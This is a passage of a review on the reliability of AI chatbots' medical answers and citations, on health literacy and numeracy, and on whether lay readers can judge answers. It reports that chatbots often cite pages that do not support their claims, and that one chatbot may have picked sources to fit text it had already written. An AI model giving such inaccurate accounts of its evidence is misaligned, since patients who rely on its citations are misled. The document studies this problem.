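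1. The team collected 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic, the r/AskDocs forum and UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. GPT-4 wrote a question based on each page. A doctor checked 100 of the questions and found that all of them matched their pages and could be answered.
2. Five models each gave a short answer to every question, with web addresses as sources.
3. GPT-4 split the answers into statements that could be checked separately. For example, it turned a sentence giving the rate of an iron-overload disease as 28.4% in men and 1.2% in women into two statements. A doctor checked 330 statements and found all of them in the original answers, although GPT-4 had missed six others.
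4. A program downloaded the sources and extracted their text.
5. GPT-4 compared every statement in an answer with every source in it, so six statements and two sources meant 12 comparisons. A statement counted as supported if at least one source backed it.

To test GPT-4 as the automated judge, three doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4's verdict matched the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on average. Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported and agreed that 105 were unsupported, so its standard was not too strict.

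| Model | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since replaced them. For the journal version, the team tested seven models on 800 questions. The newer GPT-4o with web search did about as well as GPT-4 with search had done. Roughly 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

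### From single statements to whole answers

The rate for whole answers is lower because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. If each of *n* statements is supported with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(all *n* supported) = pⁿ

If an answer contains ten statements, and each independently has a 0.9 probability of being supported by its cited sources, the probability that all ten are supported is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Only about one such answer in three would be fully supported.

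Unsupported statements tend to occur together. GPT-4 with search made 6.2 statements per answer on average, so by the formula about 10% of its answers (0.694^6.2) would be fully supported, but 54% were. One reason is that GPT-4 gave no sources in more than a fifth of its answers, and every statement in those counted as unsupported. Among the answers that did have sources, at least 68% or so (0.543 / 0.8) were fully supported. The widely quoted "nearly half" therefore includes both answers with no sources, which a patient can spot without opening a link, and answers whose sources don't support every statement.

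When GPT-4 with search answered questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, its cited sources fully supported close to 80% of the answers. They fully supported only about 30% of its answers to questions based on r/AskDocs posts, which are much closer to what patients ask.

### Support in newer systems

Agnoli and colleagues found that citation support was still poor in Google's AI Overviews in September 2026. Of 24,060 statements, they could check 12,175 against a cited page. An automated classifier judged 47.1% of these to be supported. Correcting for the classifier's strictness raised the estimate to 56.7% (confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all the statements, 20.8% made factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction.

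ChatGPT did better in the testicular cancer study. Two urologists judged that 80.1% of its sources in 2024 and 86.4% in 2026 fully supported the claims attached to them, an improvement that could be due to chance. Six of the 228 sources in 2026 gave no support at all, compared with none in 2024. One of the six was a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page about screening tissue donors, which ChatGPT had cited for where to find a sperm bank. Because Ekenci and Altan asked for references only after each answer, ChatGPT may have looked for sources to fit what it had already written.

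The two results are hard to compare because Ekenci and Altan counted sources, while Agnoli and colleagues counted statements. HealthBench questions are also often longer and messier than questions based on a patient leaflet. Cited sources probably support answers better for standard questions about a well-documented disease, as they did in SourceCheckup.

More searching doesn't necessarily produce better-supported answers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on writing research reports on a wide range of topics. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring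 may be somewhat harsh, because it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Even so, a patient who chooses a "deep research" mode to be safe may get an answer with more links that are less likely to support its claims.

A chatbot may also cite a supporting source in the wrong place. In Amani and colleagues' analysis, the citation directly after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. Other links in the same answer, or pages the chatbot had found but never cited, supported some of the remaining claims. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of these pages. SourceCheckup counts a claim as supported if any link in the answer supports it, but a patient who opens the nearest link and doesn't find the claim is unlikely to try all the others.

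### Whether support makes an answer accurate

A statement may be true without support from a source, or false because it repeats a source's mistake. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between the share of supported statements in an Overview and its score on the HealthBench checklists for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with no sources scored 40.4% on average, and those with sources scored 39.2%.

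One possible explanation is that Gemini writes much of the text from what it learned in training, and the cited sources have little influence on it. Another is that the checklists mainly penalise omissions, which citation support doesn't measure. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the Overviews lost. Automated graders also produced both measures, and their errors could hide a weak relationship.

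Amani and colleagues found that individual claims in ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy when the citation beside them supported them, compared with 2.84 for claims that no retrieved page supported. So opening the sources can help a patient catch a false statement, but not an omission.

### Whether the citations represent the evidence

A source can exist, come from a good journal and support the statement exactly, and still give the wrong impression. In the invented statin trials used earlier, the drug does cause some extra muscle pain, but about one trial in six, or two or three out of sixteen, would find none by chance. A chatbot that cited only those trials would describe each one correctly and still wrongly conclude that the drug causes no extra muscle pain.

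Liu and colleagues asked three chatbots to find individual studies on the questions covered by 20 new systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews. The average reply cited 39.2% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included. GPT-5.5 found 63.1%, Claude Sonnet 5 found 37.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17.3%, largely because GPT-5.5 cited about 16 studies per reply and Gemini about four. Users who said they were patients got slightly fewer of the included studies (36.1%) than those who said they were researchers (42.8%).

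The chatbots' odds of citing a trial rose by 50% with each doubling in its size. Citing larger trials more often isn't necessarily a fault, because they are less affected by chance, but a list of large trials doesn't replace a systematic review.

Liu and colleagues told the chatbots not to use systematic reviews, which would have made the test too easy. A patient should instead ask for the most recent systematic review. She then has only one source to check, and the people who wrote it have already looked for the studies that disagree.

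### Checking one cited trial

To check the trial behind the claim about statins and muscle pain, the woman would first have to open it. In the surgical study, Gemini 2.5 Flash linked to the relevant part of the page. The DeepSeek versions listed their references at the end, often without working links and with no sign of which statement each one supported. With a list like that, she would have to search for the title and guess which claim it belongs to.

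She may then run into a paywall. Paywalls are uncommon on the web pages that chatbots usually cite, and at least 83% of each chatbot's references in the surgical study were free to read. Trials are harder to access. In Liu and colleagues' test, only 56% of the included trials that chatbots found were open access. For the others, she could probably read only the abstract, a summary of a few hundred words.

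The abstract may not mention muscle pain. Large statin trials are usually designed to count heart attacks, strokes and deaths, and they report side effects in a later table or an appendix, perhaps under "myalgia" or "musculoskeletal disorders". If she finds the right row, she still has to understand the risk figures in it.

Next she has to judge the design, including whether the researchers assigned people to the drug at random, whether participants knew which tablets they were taking, and how the researchers asked about pain. She also has to check what the researchers compared. In the testicular cancer study, ChatGPT cited a trial comparing two doses of radiotherapy as evidence on whether to have radiotherapy or be monitored instead. Everyone in that trial had radiotherapy, so it couldn't answer the question, but a reader who saw the right disease and treatment in the title could easily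 miss this.

Finally, she has to ask whether the participants were like her. Some statin trials first give everyone the drug, then leave out people who tolerate it badly. Many also exclude people who take medicines that interact with it. Even a well-run trial of this kind provides little evidence about a woman who developed aches after starting an antibiotic. Patients outside rich countries may also find fewer trials with participants like them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 83% of clinical trial sites are in member countries of the OECD, most of which are wealthy.

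After all this, she may have confirmed the chatbot's statement without learning whether her own tablets are safe to take together. She would probably have found that out sooner from the leaflet in the box, which lists interacting medicines. Checking every source is also unrealistic, because overviews with citations had 8.5 sources on average, and at ten minutes each, one answer would take almost an hour and a half.

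### How often people open the links

People rarely open the cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on just 1% of their visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one. The study was observational, so it can't show that Overviews caused these differences. It also covered searches of every kind, and people may check more carefully when their health is at stake. If they don't, only about ten in every 1,000 people who see an unsupported medical claim in an Overview would open any of its sources, and some of those would open the wrong one.

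Chatbot users check somewhat more often, at least when researchers are observing them. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants checked references most often with ChatGPT, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking them about 12% of the time. Participants were still highly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, suggest that when checking takes a lot of effort, the presence of citations alone may signal to readers that they can stop. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why people seem satisfied with links they don't open.

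Lay people aren't the only ones who leave references unchecked. In a small survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 researchers admitted to copying reference details without checking them, and 77% of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. Primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described comparing a chatbot's answer with what they already knew, as well as looking at its sources. A patient has little to help her choose which of eight or nine links to open, whereas a doctor who notices that an answer looks odd knows which one to check.

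## How well lay readers understand medical evidence, and whether training helps

A patient who opens the right link still has to understand what it says. Most estimates of how many people can do this come from population surveys of health literacy. The share of adults with poor health literacy ranges from about 15% to more than 80% across these surveys, partly because they measure different things.

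### What the surveys measure

The main European questionnaires ask people how easy or difficult they find it to get, understand, judge and use health information, rather than testing whether they can. *Health literacy in Europe* reported the results of the first comparative survey, which covered 8,000 people in eight countries. Overall, 47% had limited health literacy, with national figures from 29% to 62%. Limited health literacy was more common among older people and those with less money or education.

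Results from newer surveys differ even more. Jordan and Löbl (2026), in *Generic health literacy of adults in Germany*, analysed 2024 survey answers from 26,817 adults. About 81% fell into the lower two of four categories, and only 3% reached the highest. In Latvia, 75.6% of 2,007 adults had limited health literacy in November 2025, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Health Literacy in Latvia*. *Health literacy in primary care users from six Spanish autonomous communities* reports limited health literacy in 37.5% of 920 people who saw a nurse between June 2025 and January 2026. For Finland in 2022 and 2023, *Factors associated with limited health literacy in a culturally diverse population* reports limited health literacy in 15% of the general population and 42% of people of migrant origin.

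The German and Finnish surveys used the same 12 questions, but it's hard to believe that five times as many Germans as Finns have trouble with health information. Jordan and Löbl treat health literacy as the fit between a person's abilities and the demands of the health system, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two systems. People in the two countries may also differ in how readily they call something difficult.

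The cut-off between "limited" and "sufficient" matters a great deal too. The Latvian survey had 47 questions with four possible answers each, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 50. A score of 33 or less counts as limited. Someone who picks the second-easiest answer every time earns two of the three available points per question, or 94 of 141:

50 × 94 / 141 ≈ 33.3

If she finds one of the 47 tasks slightly harder, she has 93 points and a score of 32.98, which puts her in the limited group. So someone in that group may still be able to follow a leaflet.

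Latvians said they had the least trouble understanding health information and the most trouble applying it. *Health Literacy is a Rising Star in Policy and Research* reports that in Slovenia, where 48% had limited health literacy, people had particular trouble judging and applying information. So people have less trouble with the terms a chatbot can explain than with judging the explanation and deciding what to do about it.

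The US national test of adult health literacy dates from 2003. In *The Health Literacy of America's Adults*, Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues (2006) placed 14% of adults at the lowest of four levels, Below Basic, 22% at Basic and 53% at Intermediate, leaving about 11% at the top level. *Evaluating the Readability, Accessibility, and Quality of Online Health Information* repeats a common claim that nearly 88% of US adults have inadequate health literacy, which probably counts everyone at the Intermediate level as inadequate.

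More recent US evidence is patchy. HealthDay's *Limited health literacy common in middle aged primary care patients* (2026) reports that 13.2% of 942 such patients in Chicago had low health literacy and 19.3% had marginal health literacy. These shares are close to the 2003 figures for the bottom two levels, but they come from one city. General reading skills have declined. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of US adults at or below the lowest main literacy level rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023.

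### Whether people know how good they are

Researchers who study online health skills also rely mostly on self-ratings. *eHEALS* (Norman and Skinner, 2006) introduced the most popular one, the eHealth Literacy Scale. People rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with eight statements such as "I can tell high-quality from low-quality health resources on the Internet". Of the 313 studies in *Performance-Based Measurement of eHealth Literacy*, 210 used this scale and only 33 tested what people could do.

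These self-ratings are a poor guide to performance. In *Does the eHealth Literacy Scale (eHEALS) Measure What it Intends to Measure?*, van der Vaart, van Deursen and colleagues (2011) had 88 Dutch adults fill in the scale and then complete nine computer assignments, from opening a health website to making a decision based on several sources. The correlation between the two scores was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the self-ratings accounted for about 3% (0.18 squared) of the variation in performance. For the assignments on finding health information, the correlation was 0.05.

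*Perceived and Performed eHealth Literacy* (Neter and Brainin, 2017) found a somewhat stronger correlation between perceived and performed skill among 82 Israelis aged 50 and over. It was 0.34, which means that one measure accounted for about 12% of the variation in the other. For judging information, the correlation was 0.24. Participants succeeded at 83% of the tasks that involved finding information, 73% for understanding it, 63% for judging it and 57% for applying it. This order matches what people in Latvia and Slovenia reported about judging and applying information, though the later tasks may just have been harder examples. A chatbot that adjusted its answers to users' own ratings of how well they understand medical information would often misjudge their ability.

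People who lack a skill may also overrate themselves. Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2025), in *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, asked 593 US adults to judge 18 headlines about cancer, six of them false, and then to say how they compared with other Americans. The worst-performing quarter placed themselves at the 60th percentile on average, when an accurate average would have been about the 13th. The middle half rated themselves about the same as the worst quarter did, and the best quarter placed themselves at the 71st.

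Part of this gap is arithmetic, because people at the bottom can hardly underrate their rank. People did fairly well when they estimated their scores instead, typically guessing one headline too low. Their main mistake seems to have been misjudging how well everyone else did. Lyons and colleagues also had these people's browsing records, and found that the poor performers visited low-credibility health sites more often. Confidence was not clearly related to these visits once the researchers accounted for actual skill. The link between skill and browsing is only a correlation, but it favours teaching people to judge claims over warning them that they are overconfident.

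People can also underestimate their own health literacy. In *Associations of Objective Functional and Subjective Health Literacy with Reproductive Health Knowledge*, 83.5% of the pregnant women studied in Hungary had adequate health literacy on a short test, but only 47.1% did by their own rating.

People who have just learned something useful may not feel better prepared. *Consulting Dr. Google* (Siebenhaar and Alpers, 2026) reports two experiments with about 250 people each. Participants were given a description of someone with a mental health problem and asked seven questions about the diagnosis and treatment. Half searched the web and the rest relied on what they knew. For social phobia, a less familiar disorder, searching raised the share of correct answers from 58% to 76% in the first experiment, and the share of people who could name the disorder from 9% to 59%. Searching made no difference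 for depression, which most people already recognised. In both experiments, people who searched felt no better prepared to make a decision than those who did not. In the first experiment, eHEALS scores did not predict who would answer correctly.

### Two calculations that patients get wrong

Understanding medical evidence also requires numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, which here are mainly risks and test results. In the 2023 survey of adult skills, 34% of US adults scored at the lowest numeracy levels, up from 29% in 2017, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *US adults face alarming declines in literacy and numeracy*.

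Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a stroke over five years from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. There are two correct ways to describe the benefit:

relative reduction = (2 − 1) / 2 = 50%

absolute reduction = 2/1,000 − 1/1,000 = 1/1,000

If a drug cuts the number of strokes among 1,000 people from two to one, it halves the risk, but 998 of them would not have had a stroke anyway. A patient who hears only that the drug "halves your risk" may picture a much larger benefit. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* gives the real example of mammography screening, where a 25% reduction in the risk of dying from breast cancer means one fewer death among 1,000 women, which implies a fall from four to three.

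Mixing relative and absolute risks can make a comparison misleading. For example, a patient might read that the drug halves the risk of stroke and causes serious bleeding in one extra person per 1,000. The benefit sounds far bigger than the harm, although each affects one person in 1,000.

The other calculation concerns test results. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* uses a mammogram as its example, with illustrative figures. The test detects 90% of cancers (its sensitivity), it wrongly flags 9% of women without cancer (its false-positive rate), and 1% of the women tested have cancer. Many people assume that a positive result is then about 90% likely to be right. Bayes' rule gives a very different answer:

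P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 9%

This is easier to see by counting people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and nine of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. So of the about 98 women who test positive, nine have cancer.

The test is still useful. A positive result raises the chance of cancer from 1% to 9%, which justifies another test, and only one of the 902 women with a negative result has cancer. The chance that a positive result is right depends heavily on who takes the test. If 10% of women like her have cancer, perhaps because they have all found a lump, a positive result is right 53% of the time. A chatbot can't do this calculation properly without information about why the doctor ordered the test.

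### How presentation changes understanding

Gigerenzer and Edwards, in *Simple tools for understanding risks*, identify three kinds of number that especially confuse patients: relative risks, conditional probabilities and probabilities for a single event. Readers easily reverse a conditional probability, such as a test's sensitivity. If 90% of women with cancer test positive, it doesn't follow that 90% of women who test positive have cancer. With a single event, a patient who hears that she has a 30% chance of a side effect might think that three patients in ten will have it, or that she will have it three days in ten.

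Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed replacing conditional probabilities with natural frequencies, which are counts of people that keep the size of each group visible, as in the example of 1,000 women above. The reader then only has to divide nine by 98, and can still see that few of the women had cancer.

Doctors also need help interpreting test results. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes how Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely a patient was to have colon cancer after a positive test for blood in the stool. The right answer was about 5%, but the physicians' estimates ranged from 1% to 99%. When another 24 received the same information as natural frequencies, 16 gave the right answer. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports a later study of 160 gynaecologists, in which 21% could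 interpret a positive mammogram from probabilities before training and 87% could after learning to convert the probabilities to natural frequencies.

The average effect is much smaller. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which about 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Even with natural frequencies, about three in four people got the wrong answer. The gynaecologists probably did better because they had medical knowledge and training as well as the easier format.

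Reviews disagree on how widely to use natural frequencies. In 2011, a Cochrane review concluded that patients and professionals understood them better than probabilities, while an article in *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that they were not the best format for the benefits and harms of treatment. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, attributed the contradiction to differing definitions. He and Hoffrage had introduced the term for test results, where the reader has to combine several numbers. A simple risk such as 2 in 1,000 doesn't require combining numbers, so there is less reason to expect readers to understand counts better than percentages there.

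### Plain language and what it can leave out

Lay readers can misunderstand medical words as well as numbers. A "positive" biopsy is usually bad news and an "unremarkable" scan is good news, the reverse of what the words suggest in ordinary speech. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that doctors' jargon leaves patients confused or reluctant to ask follow-up questions.

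A chatbot can put medical jargon into plain words, but many studies don't measure whether this helps patients understand more. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of LLMs that give health information to patients, all of which included a version of ChatGPT. Thirteen relied on panels of two to five experts. In one, ChatGPT simplified pathology reports for patients, and pathologists judged the results. Pathologists can tell whether a simplified report is correct, but they can't easily judge whether a patient would understand it.

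To measure readability, the studies often used formulas such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The formula grades a text only on how short its sentences and words are. Reversing the word order of every sentence in a leaflet would make it nonsense without changing its grade.

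Leaving information out can also make a text score as easier to read on the formula. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with aching legs, "This pain will most likely pass in a week or two, unless you have also started an antibiotic such as clarithromycin." That sentence has 21 words and 33 syllables, and scores at about grade 11. Shortened to "This pain will pass in a week or two", it scores below grade 1, but it omits the uncertainty ("most likely") and the exception that applies to her.

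DeVerna and colleagues warn that AI summaries can turn advice with caveats into simpler claims that are easier to read but more likely to mislead, though they don't measure this effect. A proper test would give some readers the original text and others the simplified one, then ask both what they would do, including in cases where an exception applies. Expert panels and readability scores can't replace this test.

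### The school trials in East Africa

Besides simplifying texts, another approach is to teach people to judge them. The best evidence for teaching comes from the Informed Health Choices project, which ran randomised trials in secondary schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results for 244 schools and 11,344 students, with an average age of about 16.

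Half of the schools, chosen at random, taught ten 40-minute lessons in a single term of 2022, after one teacher from each had attended a two- or three-day workshop. The other schools kept their usual curriculum. The lessons covered nine ideas. Some are warnings against assuming, for example, that a treatment is safe, that it works because it is new, or that personal experience is enough to show that it works. Others are about research, such as checking whether the people being compared were similar and being cautious about small studies.

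Students took a test at the end of the term and again a year later. It had 18 multiple-choice questions, two for each idea. They needed nine correct answers to pass and 14 to show mastery.

| Result | Taught, end of term | Not taught, end of term | Taught, a year later | Not taught, a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 58.1% | 25.7% | 52.6% | 28.7% |
| Mastered | 19.7% | 1.4% | 15.5% | 2.4% |
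| Average score | 54.1% | 36.7% | 50.7% | 38.8% |

After adjustment for differences between schools, the lessons raised the pass rate by 33.3 percentage points at first and by 25.6 points a year later. According to *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*, the effect was largest in Rwanda, where 50.5% of students who had taken the lessons passed after a year, compared with 19.5% of those who had not.

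These are large effects for less than seven hours of teaching, but students without the lessons scored little better than the 33.3% average that guessing would give. After the lessons, the average student still got about half the questions wrong, and a year later only about one in six had mastered the material. Students who read English less well were less likely to pass.

Chesire and colleagues report that students retained 88% of what they had learned. They subtracted the 10.8% who would pass by guessing from both pass rates:

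(52.6 − 10.8) / (58.1 − 10.8) ≈ 88%

This calculation leaves out the schools without lessons, where the pass rate rose slightly over the year. The advantage over those schools fell from 33.3 to 25.6 percentage points, so about 77% of it remained. The paper also reports that students forgot about half of what they had learned about one idea, that treatments rarely have dramatic effects. This seems to be a mistake, because it relies on a figure of 21.3% in a table, while the text and the student counts both give 29.4%. The higher figure implies that students retained about 89% of what they had learned about this idea, similar to the other ideas.

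About 27% of students missed the second test, but even on the most pessimistic assumptions about them, the lessons raised the average score by an estimated 11.1 points. A more serious limitation is that the questions closely matched the lessons. The test therefore shows that students learned what the project taught, but not how they would handle a long, fluent answer from a chatbot. None of the nine ideas concerns tracing a source or noticing what an answer has left out.

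The teachers' results suggest that adults can learn this too. A year later, 73.1% of those who had taught the lessons showed mastery, compared with 12.5% of the other teachers. But those who taught the lessons had also attended a workshop, so they had far more practice than most patients get.

### From better scores to better decisions

Chesire and colleagues asked ten students from each school to recall a health claim they had come across in the past week, to see whether students used the lessons outside the classroom. The students had to identify the recommended action, the promised effect and the basis for the claim, and then judge how reliable it was. Among those who identified all three correctly, 61.6% of students who had been taught the lessons judged the reliability correctly, compared with 41.8% of those who had not been taught them.

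Most students didn't get that far. Among all who attempted the exercise, about 23% of taught students and 12% of the others completed all four steps correctly for a real claim. The lessons nearly doubled the success rate, but more than three-quarters of the students who took them still failed at least one step.

The evidence that training improves decisions is weaker still. Students also said whether they would follow the advice and why. Those who had taken the lessons mentioned the claim's reliability somewhat more often than those who had not (42.2% compared with 34.1%) and personal experience somewhat less often (83.5% compared with 90.4%), but both differences could be due to chance. Personal experience remained a very common reason even among students who had learned not to rely on it alone. The diary recorded students' reasons but not whether their choices were good, and nobody followed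 up their health.

About 18% of taught students found the lessons stressful or very stressful, and 26% reported other disadvantages. Half of the teachers had seen students sometimes or often rely on the unreliable claims that the lessons used as examples. The trial can't show whether the lessons caused this or the students already believed the claims, but anyone who teaches with such examples should check that students don't remember a claim but forget that it is unreliable.

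### What training could add for a patient

These lessons work best when people learn them before they are ill. The students learned in a classroom over a term, while a patient with a worrying symptom may have only a few minutes, may be in pain, and has much more at stake. In a US survey from early 2026 that DeVerna and colleagues cite, 65% of people who used AI for health advice said a major reason was that they wanted information quickly. Someone in a hurry is unlikely to work through nine principles, even if they once learned them well.

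Short habits are more likely to help. A patient could ask a chatbot, "Out of 1,000 people like me, how many have this problem with the treatment, and how many without it?" If the chatbot has the right figures, its answer would give her the absolute risks without her having to calculate them from a relative risk. After a simplified answer, she could also ask who the advice doesn't apply to, which might recover a missing exception. Both questions follow from research on risk formats and simplification, but that research tested people reading fixed texts, so it isn't yet known how well the questions work in a conversation.

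The East African lessons would help the woman on the statin somewhat. She would know that one forum post can't show that the drug caused the pain, and that she should weigh the benefits of stopping against the harms. She would not learn from them that her antibiotic matters, because the lessons cover principles of evidence, not facts about particular drugs.

Jordan and Löbl argue that services should make good decisions easier, and that efforts to improve health literacy should not focus mainly on individuals. The size of the training effects supports this view. If most students still fail to assess a real claim after ten lessons, a chatbot that includes absolute risks and exceptions unprompted would probably help more people than a course that teaches them to ask for this information.

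## Whether lay people can tell a good answer from a bad one

When researchers asked lay people to rate medical answers of known quality, people gave good and bad answers nearly the same ratings. Yet a patient who can't assess a trial may feel able to judge an answer by how it reads. Most chatbot users say they check what they read, but some ways of checking work much better than others.

### Rating answers of known quality

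In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The study classed 44% of the AI answers as low in accuracy, meaning that most of the verdicts on them were "maybe" or "no".

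The researchers then ran three experiments with 100 participants each. Everyone read ten questions, each with one answer drawn at random from 30 answers by doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate AI answers. In one experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing their source, and imagined that they had asked the questions themselves.

| Rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
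| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying (out of 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (out of 5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |

Participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. One question was whether lung reduction surgery will fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drain between the ribs. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery may help but that this is "not guaranteed". Nothing in that answer would make a lay reader suspicious, and its caution might even be reassuring.

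The results are somewhat less alarming than the paper's title. An answer could fall into the inaccurate group with one "yes" and three "maybes", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians graded accuracy, not harm, so the experiment can't show how often people would have followed dangerous advice. The doctors' answers were a weak standard of comparison, since some were hurried forum replies full of typing errors. Participants could recognize quality to some extent, since they called 13% of the inaccurate AI answers invalid and only 5% of the accurate ones.

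In another of the experiments, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is no better than chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Professionals may do no better, since licensed mental health clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* also guessed at roughly chance level. But chatbot users already know that an AI wrote the answer, so participants' ratings of the answers matter more here than their guesses about who wrote them.

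The 44% figure can't be used to judge current chatbots, because GPT-3 is long obsolete and its answers averaged only about 40 words. The finding about readers probably still applies, because newer models write at least as fluently and their readers have no more medical training than before. Longer answers give readers more to compare with what they know, but errors are also harder to notice when more correct text surrounds them.

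### Ratings of newer chatbots

A very small study with newer models found the same weakness. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 30 questions from the r/AskDocs forum. Five physicians and ten lay people then rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and scored ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and urgency, but the lay raters scored all three about equally well.

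The physicians, however, scored medical accuracy, while the lay raters scored how trustworthy, clear and usable an answer was. Equally clear answers can differ in accuracy. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. This result is only weak evidence that a reader who prefers the clearest answer may sometimes choose a worse one, because there were just ten lay raters, with an average age of about 25.

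People notice some errors. *But it sounded confident* reports that participants largely agreed with accurate chatbot advice, but that they were highly sceptical of inaccurate advice in some scenarios and fairly accepting of it in others.

Errors in long answers are hard to find even for people with some expertise. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, some from prompts designed to produce errors. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers first checked each answer section by section, and GPT-5 also looked for errors. Medical experts then judged 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the first readers had disagreed with each other or one of them had disagreed with GPT-5.

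The experts found errors in about 703 of those sections, and a typical first reader had caught only about 117 of them (17%). Readers rarely objected to something the experts considered correct. The experts saw the comments of whoever had flagged a section, which may have made them quicker to find fault, so the true share caught could be higher. But unlike a worried patient, these readers were looking for errors, and many had medical training.

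### Distrust of AI and belief in one answer

People trust medical advice less when they think it comes from an AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same replies to four patients about subjects such as acid reflux and giving up smoking. They varied only the stated author, which was a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. In the second of two experiments, with 1,230 people in the UK, participants were also less willing to follow the advice.

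These effects were small. In the first experiment, the average reliability ratings for "doctor" and "AI" differed by 0.28 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the "doctor" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The label also had no clear effect on curiosity. In the AI group, 18.5% saved a link to the supposed chatbot, and 19.3% of the doctor group saved a link to the supposed doctors' service.

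People also trust doctors less for using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent and less trustworthy if the description mentioned any use of AI, including for administrative work.

Surveys of chatbot users have found very different levels of trust. In a Gallup poll from late 2025, reported by Swenson and Sanders (2026) in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, about a third of people who had recently used AI for health information trusted its accuracy, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. In a Harris Poll of 2,057 US adults a few months later, published as Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026), 88% of users said they trusted the information, though only 14% trusted it completely. The gap probably comes largely from the wording, since many of Gallup's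 neutral respondents might say they "somewhat" trust AI if they had to pick a side.

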